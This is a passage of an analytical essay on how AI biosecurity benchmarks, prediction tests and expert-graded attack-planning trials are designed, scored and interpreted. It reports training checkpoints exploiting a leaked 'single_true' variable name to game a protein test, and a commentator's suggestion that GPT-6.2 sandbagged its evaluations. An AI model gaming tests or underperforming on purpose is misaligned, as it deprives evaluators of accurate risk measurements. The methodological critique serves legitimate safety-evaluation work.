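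Refusals can't fully explain the lower scores on the scenarios, because models that answered all or nearly all of the questions also did noticeably worse on them. The difference in questions could fully explain the gap. To find out whether it does, a tester would need to ask about the same 32 functions twice, once plainly and once inside a harmless scenario that gives the model no reason to refuse.

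### ProtocolQA in both forms

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with an error introduced, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. A similar question about baking might give a bread recipe that allows five minutes for the dough to rise, say that the loaf came out dense and ask how to fix the recipe. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, describes the original multiple-choice format as a concession to make grading easier.

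OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, and scores on them have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score of 41.36% is 2.7 standard errors below the 54% threshold, while its refusal-adjusted score of 45.37% is 1.8 below. The threshold is also uncertain, because only about four of the 19 scientists scored above it. The model probably scores below the top fifth of scientists on this test, but the margin is not secure if refusals are counted in its favour.

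These scores look low beside earlier results on the multiple-choice version, LAB-Bench, which Epoch AI considered largely saturated in June 2025, more than a year before Astra's release. The contrast suggests that the answer options helped models a lot, and that a test can stop distinguishing between systems that still have much to learn about the skill. It doesn't show how much the options helped, because OpenAI doesn't report a multiple-choice score for Astra on the same 108 questions and the older scores come from different models.

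Even a paired comparison would give only an upper limit on how much the options help. Suppose a model scored 90% with the options and 41% without them. Some of the 49-point difference would come from recognition, elimination and cues. Some could also come from questions that become vague without the options, or from a grader who rejects a workable fix because it isn't the one in the key. Vagueness or strict grading is a real possibility because most of the scientists missed close to half or more of the errors in the protocols, which OpenAI describes as "egregious". Giving scientists both versions would help to separate these explanations. If their scores also fell sharply without the options, the most likely cause would be the conversion to open-ended questions, or help that the options give people too, rather than a weakness specific to the models.

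LABBench2 can't isolate the effect of the format either. Its protocol questions, ProtocolQA2, are open-response, but they also use longer and more complex protocols, some of them unpublished, and some require the model to find the error in a PDF. Across the task families the two benchmarks share, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to the combination of open answers and more realistic settings.

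The same benchmark shows that free answers also allow guessing. Models tend to suggest several changes to a faulty protocol, and one of them might match the key by chance. ProtocolQA2 therefore requires models to name a single important error. Chandak and colleagues have a similar worry about models that give vague or multiple answers to get past an automatic grader, but they didn't test for it.

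### The saturation record

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Benchmarks with automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were the virology test, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public multiple-choice benchmarks that Epoch AI tracked. By the time of the review, they clearly outscored the experts and were approaching perfect scores. The virology test was the exception, with a top score of 43.8%.

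Epoch AI also corrected Anthropic's claim that the virology test was saturated because its model beat the expert baseline. A model can outscore experts and still have room to improve. A score of 43.8% would be near the ceiling only if more than half the questions had wrong answer keys or were otherwise unanswerable, which Epoch AI considered implausible because the questions had been extensively reviewed.

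Scores on the virology test can still rise. Astra's 55.78% is 12 points above that earlier record, although OpenAI and SecureBio count refusals differently, which affects comparisons of a few points. On another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Astra scored 65.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%. That test may be reaching its limit, or the newer model may just not be better at this subject. WMDP gives even less information about leading models, since both models scored 84.8% on OpenAI's sample.

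Removing the answer options doesn't prevent saturation. OpenAI suspects that both its multiple-choice test on tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, which has short written answers, are saturated. Astra scored 63.46% on TroubleshootingBench even with refusals counted as correct. Errors in the answer key or questions that lack the information needed to answer them could cap scores near this level.

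Some multiple-choice questions are still difficult for current models. Laurent and colleagues report this of LAB-Bench's questions about specific entries in biological databases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that Meta's open-weight model and the models it was compared with scored below the expert baseline on every LAB-Bench task tested except one about scientific papers. A test that the best models of the day have saturated can still be useful for a smaller model.

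### Stored facts and laboratory experience

The criticism that multiple-choice tests measure recall is strongest for questions whose answer is in one particular document. LitQA, the LAB-Bench task on scientific papers, consists of such questions. When Meta gave models a tool to search a library containing all the relevant papers, their accuracy rose dramatically. The models had failed mostly because they didn't know the relevant fact, and they could use it once they found it.

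O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar experiment on biothreat-related knowledge. They had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when they could read the abstract that contained the answer, so the filtering had removed stored facts and left the ability to use them largely intact. This result is partly built in, since the instructions asked for questions that would be trivial with the abstract at hand. But it fits with Epoch AI's view of WMDP, many of whose questions reminded its reviewers of a science quiz. (Epoch AI suggests a reason: WMDP's designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, and measuring practical laboratory knowledge was less of a priority.)

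ProtocolQA is harder to classify, because a model might work out why the described failure happened, or it might remember the published protocol and notice which step has changed. Epoch AI raises the related objection that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so spotting an artificial error in it may not be a skill anyone needs.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in total, by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed outcome. Twelve other scientists provided the expert baseline, which gave an indicative threshold of 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44% before any adjustment for refusals.

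Astra did better on unpublished protocols than on published ones, the opposite of what would be expected if it relied mainly on recall. It scored about 13 points below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, and 12 points above it on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. Both tests ask for short written answers, so multiple choice can't explain the difference. The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because an unfamiliar protocol may disadvantage people more than it does a model. But Astra's own score was also higher on the unpublished protocols (48% compared with 41%). This evidence isn't decisive, because the two tests differ in too many other ways, including the kinds of errors and the strictness of the answer keys.

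A model is also unlikely to earn most of its marks on the virology test or OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions by repeating a sentence it has read, since both were meant to draw on unpublished experience. It could still remember a similar failure from a thesis or an online forum and apply the same fix. Human specialists often do this too, and it falls somewhere between recall and reasoning. The distinction hardly matters for a novice with a known problem, as long as the advice works, but it matters more for an expert attempting something new, because the model may have no similar case to remember.

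Even the best troubleshooting questions don't test what Epoch AI calls "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by repeating a procedure. A question can cover only what its writer could put into words, so neither multiple choice nor a written answer tests whether someone can physically carry out the step. Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk consider this a serious gap. Epoch AI thinks they overstate it somewhat, since expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, but it agrees that settling the matter would require trials in a real laboratory.

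## Exact answers taken from unpublished experiments

Unpublished protocols make recall harder, but someone still has to write the answers. A tester can avoid writing them by taking the answers from an experiment that a laboratory has done but not published. The model predicts the results, and a program compares the predictions with the measurements.

Suppose a bakery has baked 200 loaves from slightly different recipes, measured their heights and kept the figures private. A tester gives a model all 200 recipes and the heights of 100 loaves, and asks it to predict the other 100 heights, which are the "held-out" results. The model can't have read them anywhere, and the tester can check its predictions against the measurements without knowing enough about bread to judge its reasoning. If one odd recipe gave a very tall loaf, a model that predicted this gets credit even if every baker would have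 disagreed. The highest level of skill the test can measure therefore depends on how good the measurements are.

Keeping the data private stops a model from looking up the exact results, but the model can still use what other people have published about similar cases. For the SHP2 task, OpenAI therefore excluded the best-known altered versions of the protein from the held-out set. The protection ends when the laboratory publishes its results, so these tests need a steady supply of new experiments.

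### Four tests and their metrics

OpenAI ran four prediction tests on GPT-6 Astra. None of the scores reached its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical. The same four tests appear in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers OpenAI's life-science model.

| Test | What the model predicts | Metric | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
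| Viral-vector packaging | How well altered virus shells package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | How single changes affect SHP2 | Mean R² | 0.60 | 0.40 (helpful-only version 0.35) |
| Cell entry | Which pairings of virus protein and animal receptor allow entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 (helpful-only version 0.45) |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 (helpful-only version 12.58) |

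The packaging test, which the company Dyno Therapeutics developed, uses AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The model gets 5,000 altered versions of the virus's protein shell with their measured packaging rates, and ranks another 1,100. It can write code and search the web. (OpenAI describes the data behind the other three tests as unpublished, but doesn't say so of these.)

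Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's predicted and actual rank. Suppose a baker predicts that five loaves will rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in height, and they actually rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th. Four of the differences are 1 and one is 0, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random orderings average 0. Doubling every predicted height would not change the score, because only the order counts.

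A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available protein language model, scores 0.288 on the packaging test. The scores are easier to interpret as choices between pairs. If the predictions and measurements follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the simple method would pick the better of two random shells about 60% of the time, Astra 68%, and a model at the threshold 71%. The standard error of Astra's score is only about 0.02, so Astra is probably below the threshold. But the step from 68% to 71% is small, and it's hard to see why it would make a model much more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so there was no progress between the two models.

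For SHP2, the company Velocity Bio measured how 411 single changes affect the protein in three sets of conditions. The model sees about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. Some of the altered proteins are surprisingly active, so a model that assumes every change does damage will miss them. The metric is R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

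R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)²/Σ(measured − average)²

Four cakes need 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes in the oven. The average is 35, and guessing 35 for every cake gives squared errors that add up to 500. A cook who predicts 25, 30, 35 and 50 is wrong by 5 minutes on two cakes, so her squared errors add up to 50 and her R² is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. Unlike rank correlation, R² is lower when predictions are on the wrong scale. If she predicted double the correct time for each cake, the order would still be right, but her R² would be −9.8.

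Astra's R² of 0.40 means that its squared errors were 40% smaller than those from guessing the average. Sol scored 0.30. With around 200 held-out changes, the standard error of a single R² near 0.40 is roughly 0.05, so the differences between Sol, Astra and the helpful-only version could largely be noise. The 0.60 threshold is far enough away that noise probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The helpful-only version did slightly worse than the public one, which suggests that refusals weren't lowering the public model's score.

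The cell-entry data come from an academic laboratory that tested proteins from three bat coronaviruses against receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI asks models to predict and rank the held-out measurements and combines the results in a composite score, but its description of the test doesn't give the formula, which makes the score hard to interpret. A composite for baking forecasts, for example, might be half rank correlation and half accuracy at saying whether each loaf will rise. A forecaster who scores 0.8 on one part and 0.4 on the other would get the same 0.6 as one who scores 0.6 on both. If half the loaves rise, someone guessing at random would average 0 on the ranking and 0.5 on the yes-or-no part, for a composite of 0.25. Without knowing what random guessing would score on OpenAI's test, a reader can't tell how much skill 0.42 represents.

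The evolution test follows phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. Researchers let the two evolve together for 30 days and sequenced their DNA daily. The model starts with the first day's data and predicts which mutations will appear later, then gets the second day's data and predicts again, and so on. Each time, it rates how likely every possible mutation is. The metric is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The penalty grows quickly for outcomes the model had almost ruled out, from 0.69 for an outcome given a 50% chance to 4.61 for one given 1%.

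If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, Astra's score of 13.13 corresponds to giving the observed mutations a typical probability of about 1 in 500,000. The threshold of 9.40 corresponds to about 1 in 12,000, roughly 42 times higher. These probabilities are small because there are many candidates. Spreading the probability evenly over M candidates would score ln M, so an even guess among 500,000 candidates would also score about 13.13. OpenAI doesn't give the number of candidates. If it is below 500,000, Astra did worse than an even guess, which can happen to a model that knows some biology but is overconfident.

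### How noise caps the score

Measurements include random error, which no model can predict. Suppose the bakery's ruler is so crude that random error makes up 30% of the variance in the recorded heights. A model that predicted the true height of every loaf exactly would still get an R² of about 0.70. Its ordinary correlation with the recorded heights would be about √0.70, or 0.84, and the effect on a rank correlation is similar.

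Measurement noise limits how high a model can score. If noise made up 30% of the variance in the SHP2 data, Astra's 0.40 would be 57% of the best achievable score and the 0.60 threshold would be 86% of it. If noise made up more than 40%, even a perfect model would be expected to fall short of the threshold and so not trigger a warning. OpenAI's descriptions of the four tests don't include figures on how repeatable the measurements are, so an outsider can't tell how close either case is to the real noise level.

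Laboratories can estimate the noise by repeating the experiment. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two runs approximates the share of the variance that isn't noise. Averaging several runs raises the best possible R², which would go from 0.70 to about 0.90 with four measurements of each loaf. This is an advantage over expert-written keys, where asking more experts doesn't remove a misconception that they share. But repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias in the measuring method, such as the error from a ruler that starts at the wrong mark.

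Evolution adds randomness that better instruments can't remove, since the same populations might acquire different mutations if the researchers repeated the experiment. Even a perfect forecaster of a fair coin scores 0.69 per toss, and the best possible score on the phage–plasmid test is also above zero, by an unknown amount. OpenAI based its threshold partly on a simple statistical forecast, which uses the genes and positions that mutated repeatedly in other lines of the experiment. The model gets only the history of the line it is predicting, so the forecast apparently uses information the model lacks. A model could therefore do worse than the forecast and still understand the biology quite well.

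### Where judgement returns

Although a program marks the predictions, people decide what to predict, and they can't choose the most relevant experiment because experiments are harder to justify the closer they come to a real threat. The cell-entry experiment introduced no new mutations and used virus particles that couldn't reproduce, and phages don't infect people. OpenAI acknowledges that the cell-entry task is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands for, but argues that both need some of the same abilities, such as reasoning about protein structures and turning a descriptive literature into numerical predictions. This is plausible, but as with other proxy tasks, a good score can't confirm that the abilities are shared.

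The thresholds depend even more on opinion. For the tests of practical laboratory skill, OpenAI mostly based them on the scores of scientists who had taken the same test. For the three newer prediction tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts, and it says setting each threshold was difficult. It based the packaging threshold on expert guidance and describes that threshold as preliminary too.

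Experts answering a survey like this have little experience of what they are asked to judge. A protein engineer may know what an R² of 0.60 looks like on a chart, but has probably never seen how much a model with that score would help someone design a pathogen. Nobody has data on that, so the experts can't check their opinions against results as they could with a forecast about their own experiments. Fourteen people who agree on 0.60 may share a good intuition, or they may have picked a familiar round number.

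OpenAI could have given the prediction tasks to specialists with the same data and software. This would show whether a model predicts better than the people it might advise, a comparison that is easier to interpret than one with a surveyed threshold. It still wouldn't show how much skill a dangerous design needs. If the best specialists scored 0.35 on SHP2, Astra's 0.40 would look more worrying than it does compared with 0.60, even though its predictions would be the same.

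### A clue in a variable name

Unpublished data can still leak through the software around a test. OpenAI's retired protein-binding test used private laboratory results on 43 target proteins. Each problem had five candidate proteins, designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and the model had to work out which ones did. OpenAI had tried to block the obvious shortcuts. The five candidates were very similar, and all had promising ratings from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so picking the highest rating wouldn't work.

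Exactly one candidate in each problem worked, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. If only the exact set earns credit, as on the virology test, a random guess about which of five candidates work succeeds about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). Someone who knows nothing about proteins but knows that only one candidate works can guess correctly 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the 30% threshold.

Some versions of the model saved during training detected this by inspecting their computer environment, where the name of one variable included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered the problem by reading transcripts of the models' work. The score alone wouldn't have revealed it, because a model could have reached 20% either by using the clue or by having more knowledge of biology. The clue resembles the overlong right answers in WMDP, except that it was in the test's software, where question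 reviewers might never look.

The finished Astra doesn't seem to have benefited. It and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while Sol scored 7.6%. A score of zero is suspicious, since blind guessing over hundreds of problems should produce a few correct answers. If only the exact set counted, a model that habitually named two or more candidates would score zero however much it knew. OpenAI doesn't explain the result, which is better evidence of a problem with the test or the model's way of answering than of complete ignorance about protein binding.

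### Forecasting hypotheses and inventing methods

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers Astra's successor. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of two new tests, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, which OpenAI calls exploratory.

Bio-Probe tests predictions about hypotheses rather than measurements. Seven academics supplied 21 private results from experiments they did in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

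The Brier score is a common way to mark such estimates. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a hypothesis 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the experiment supports it and 0.64 if it doesn't, so overconfidence leads to higher, worse scores. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

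With only 21 results, only a large effect would be visible. If there were one hypothesis per result and half of them were true, someone tossing a coin would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a model would need to score about 71% before chance became an unlikely explanation. A high score could also reflect the balance of outcomes, because scientists tend to test ideas they expect to work. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported their hypotheses, a model that always answered "yes" would also score 71%. It would be useful to compare the model's score with that of the academics' own forecasts, recorded before they did the experiments.

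In EUREKA-Bench, the model must develop and implement a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. A program then measures how accurately the method predicts held-out results, so an idea that merely sounds clever can't get a good score. OpenAI's reason for the test is that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

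OpenAI grades the novelty of the approach separately from its accuracy. It is looking for methods that are both original and accurate, and a single combined score would hide the difference between a standard method that works very well and an original one that barely works. But novelty can't be checked against a measurement, so the grader has to know which methods already exist and decide how different a new one must be. A grader who doesn't recognise an obscure published method will mistake it for a new one, and a grader who sees every new method as a variation on an old one will miss a real advance. The grader's ability therefore limits the novelty half of the test, while the other half can measure accuracy beyond what any grader could judge.

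### Goals, designs and laboratory work

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that GPT-6.2 made only small net progress on OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests. Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, found large improvements. As a best guess, the commentary suggests that the model may have noticed OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed. This is possible, but the two results don't conflict. Sequitur's simulation required the model to plan several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, none of which is part of predicting a number. A model could improve a lot at one and hardly at all at the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology and no distinct step change, which fits uneven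 progress at least as well as it fits sandbagging.

In a prediction test, someone else has already chosen the question, designed the candidates and done the experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) instead tested how well AI agents choose what to do next. (This benchmark, from the company Gamow Labs, is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) They took 20 decision points from private laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave the agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to commit to the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge.

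That result suggests that a good forecaster may still be a poor research planner. But the criteria come from the laboratory's decisions, and a laboratory can make a poor decision or overlook a better one. A record of what scientists chose is closer to an expert's answer key than to an experimental result, which is a fact about the world.

A model can also succeed at design when it is mediocre at prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five different targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. It also reports that predicting a protein's complete structure remained a clear weakness.

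Part of the explanation is that a designer can make many candidates and keep the few that work, while R² and rank correlation are calculated from the failures as well. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, Astra's packaging score implies that someone who tested only its ten top-ranked shells out of 1,100 would get shells averaging about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.7 at the threshold score. A model below the threshold can therefore already save a laboratory a good deal of trial and error, if the laboratory can make and test the candidates.

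None of these tests covers choosing a harmful goal, because the tester always supplies the task. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether the model would come up with new threats from vague prompts, and they judged it weak at this. They had no held-out result to compare its ideas with, so the finding depends on what the two experts could recognise as new and workable.

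## Expert judgement of open-ended plans and designs

An attacker has to work out which questions to ask and make every later decision, whereas a prediction test gives the model a ready-made question. Assessors therefore also give the model a goal and ask for a complete plan. No answer key could list every good plan, so experts have to read and judge each one.

### What a plan adds

Suppose a cook has to plan a hot dinner for 200 people in a village hall. She chooses a menu, and a plain stew may serve her better than an ambitious roast. She works out the order of the steps so that everything is ready at eight. She also has to notice problems nobody has mentioned, such as the hall having no refrigerator, and make the parts of the plan fit together, since an excellent recipe that needs three ovens won't work in a kitchen with one. A multiple-choice test could ask about the refrigerator, but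 reading the question would remind her to think about it.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study in which 15 small teams played attackers and planned biological attacks. One team chose a route that avoided the hardest scientific work, put its effort into the rest of the plan and got the highest score in the main comparison. Another got its biology wrong and built the rest of its plan on the mistake. Questions about separate facts would probably not have revealed the first team's good choice or how the second team's error affected the rest of its plan.

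### How experts grade a plan

Graders need a scale on which each number means the same thing to everyone. RAND used an *anchored scale*, which attaches a description to every score. A plan with catastrophic flaws got 1, and a flawless, fully achievable plan would have got 9. Good anchors are hard to write. On this scale, a plan with "only minor flaws" gets 6 and a plan that "lacks major flaws" gets 8, so a grader who took the wording literally could defend either score for the same plan. This ambiguity probably made little difference, because no plan averaged as high as 6. Each score was a *global rating*, a single overall judgement reached without adding up separate criteria.

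Graders should also not know which plans had help from a model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people in which the graders were not told this. Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, so an experienced grader might still guess who had used it. An editor could first rewrite every answer in the same style, but might accidentally correct a mistake.

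Each grader should score the plans alone. RAND collected first scores from four biology experts and four security experts before they met, and each expert scored only the part of the plan in their own field. OpenAI had one expert score the answers, a second expert confirm the scores, and a model check them again. Confirming a score is a weaker check than scoring independently, because the second expert starts from the first expert's score and needs a reason to change it.

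RAND's graders then met for two days and used the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained it first, followed by the expert with the highest. The others added anything the first two had left out, and everyone submitted a final score. This lets a single grader who has spotted a serious flaw tell the rest. Mouton and colleagues report that scores fell by more than half a point on average between the first round and the last.

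Finally, someone has to combine the scores. RAND defined a plan's viability as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores:

Viability = √(B × O)

The team with the mistaken biology scored 1.25 for B and 4.50 for O. An ordinary average would give it 2.88, but the geometric mean gives 2.37 because it lets a high score offset less of a low one. Even 2.37 is generous for a plan that needs both halves to work. A stricter rule would use the lower score, 1.25.

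### Two studies from 2024

Both early studies tested models that current systems have long surpassed, so their methods now matter more than their results.

RAND's main comparison assigned 12 three-person teams to four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also each had one of two unnamed language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30 out of 9 for viability, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

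A modest benefit from the models could easily have gone unnoticed. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. In the usual calculation, however, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.22 points would take about (1/0.22)² ≈ 21 times as many, or some 250 teams.

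Extra graders wouldn't have solved this, because the teams themselves differed too much. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third consisted of experienced users of language models and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The chat logs showed that this team had relied on careful reading of the scientific literature, which makes its score weaker evidence that skilled users could get dangerous help from a model. Only four experts graded its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other scores. If discussion had lowered this score by half a point as well, the team would have finished behind the best main team, which scored 5.11.

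The participants' impressions were a poor guide to the quality of their plans. One team told the researchers that its model had supplied the information the team needed, but its plan got the lowest viability score of the 12 main teams.

OpenAI's study had more people and shorter tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version didn't refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41.

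None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, so each would need a p-value below 0.1%. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also points out that such corrections protect against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a danger may be much worse.

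As a precaution, OpenAI based each of the five tasks on a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. The tasks therefore didn't test whether people could put a whole plan together. Within a task, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This rule is realistic, but it means a grader's decision about one early step can change the score by several points.

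### The fivefold threshold

Anthropic ran a trial closer to RAND's for Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against detailed written criteria. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%.

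Anthropic expressed the uplift as a ratio, which was 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. Epoch AI found this confusing because the internet group scored 25%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio is 4, so even a flawless plan from every participant could not have reached a ratio of 5. Epoch AI adds that the numbers could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the system card doesn't give the range.

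The alternative threshold has the same problem, since 25% plus 80 percentage points is 105%. Because scores stop at 100%, either threshold can be reached only if the internet group scores 20% or less. The lower limit of 2.8 could be reached, because it corresponds to a score of 70%, so a model in this trial could leave the acceptable zone but not enter the zone of significant risk.

We can only guess how this happened, but the multiplier may originally have applied to an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic says that its thresholds came from a threat analysis, and that it adopted a similar threshold for the written trial even though such trials are much weaker proxies for the real world. An untrained attacker's chance of success could rise fivefold from 1% to 5%, but the same increase in marks would require a score above 100% if people without the model already earn a quarter of the points.

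Ratios also depend heavily on how strict the graders are. If a harsher panel had taken 5 points off every plan, the averages would have been 58% and 20%, and the ratio would have risen to 2.9, above the acceptable limit. If a more lenient panel had added 5 points, the averages would have been 68% and 30%, for a ratio of 2.3. The difference between the averages is 38 points in all three cases.

The small groups add more uncertainty. Anthropic reports both averages with a margin of ±13 points. If that is the spread between participants and each group had nine people, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. Anthropic concluded that 2.53, though under the limit, was close enough to it that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which seems right. On the other hand, every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% did not mean that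 63% of the plans would have worked.

### Expert verdicts in 2026

Anthropic's more recent assessments rely on similar trials and on experts who question the model directly. *Section 2*, an online summary of that section of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports both. More than 12 experts rated how much the model helped them, and the median rating was 2 out of 4. They described it as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but didn't consistently produce new insights. It had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to prefer complicated solutions to practical ones. In a separate trial, people used the model to write virology protocols, which contained 4.3 critical failures on average.

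A panel's median rating can hide disagreement among the experts. If seven experts give a rating of 2 and the other five give 0, the median is 2, and it is still 2 if those five give 4 instead. The second result should worry a developer much more, especially if the five experts who gave a 4 work on the most dangerous subjects. Red-teaming is a search for serious problems, so one expert's well-supported concern deserves a follow-up even when most of the panel found no problem.

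Opinions about one model can also affect decisions about later ones. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so the quality of the earlier verdict on Mythos Preview still matters.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examines how Anthropic decided that a later model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agree with the conclusion but think it relies too heavily on a few people's subjective judgements. By their reading, the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also criticise Anthropic for not having outsiders check this part of its own assessment, although it did so for other risks.

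The panel that judged GPT-6.2 weak at inventing threats from vague prompts was even smaller, with only two experts. According to the system card passages that Turner quotes, they used a version of the model without the usual safeguards and played an early-stage attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into something new. OpenAI published no specific findings because these could draw attention to harmful ideas.

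That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders very little to assess. The verdict is reasonable evidence that a vague request doesn't readily produce an idea that would alarm a specialist. It is weak evidence about what a specialist could get from the model with detailed guidance, because the exercise deliberately excluded it. The experts wrote one internal report, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they reached their opinions separately. If they worked together, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had judged independently.

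If 30 conversations produce no worrying idea, the true rate of such ideas could still be as high as about 10% (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of conversations). With 300 conversations, the limit is about 1%. If the experts recognise only half of the worrying ideas, both limits double. OpenAI could publish the number of conversations, the rating scale and each expert's separate score without revealing any biology. It could also mix in ideas from human specialists, without telling the experts which were which, and report how often the experts recognised the good ones.

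A positive verdict would have been easier to interpret, because if two specialists had found a plausible new threat, their finding would stand even if they had missed ten others. The strength of a negative verdict depends on how thoroughly they searched.

### When graders disagree

*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which independent graders give the same response the same score. One common measure compares the real variation between plans with the total variation in their scores:

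Reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of grading error)

A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in scores reflects the plans, and 0.5 means that half of it is grading error. Grading error hides uplift. Researchers usually describe the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and error makes the standard deviation larger without changing the average difference. The difference that a study observes is therefore

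Observed difference = true difference × √reliability

With a true difference of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the observed difference is about 0.35. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the observed difference, so the study needs twice as many as it would with perfectly reliable grading. Averaging the scores of several independent graders recovers some of the loss. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The table shows the effect on a study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 at the usual 5% level, with one plan per participant.

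| Graders per plan | Reliability | Observed difference | Participants per group | Plans read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 125 | 250 |
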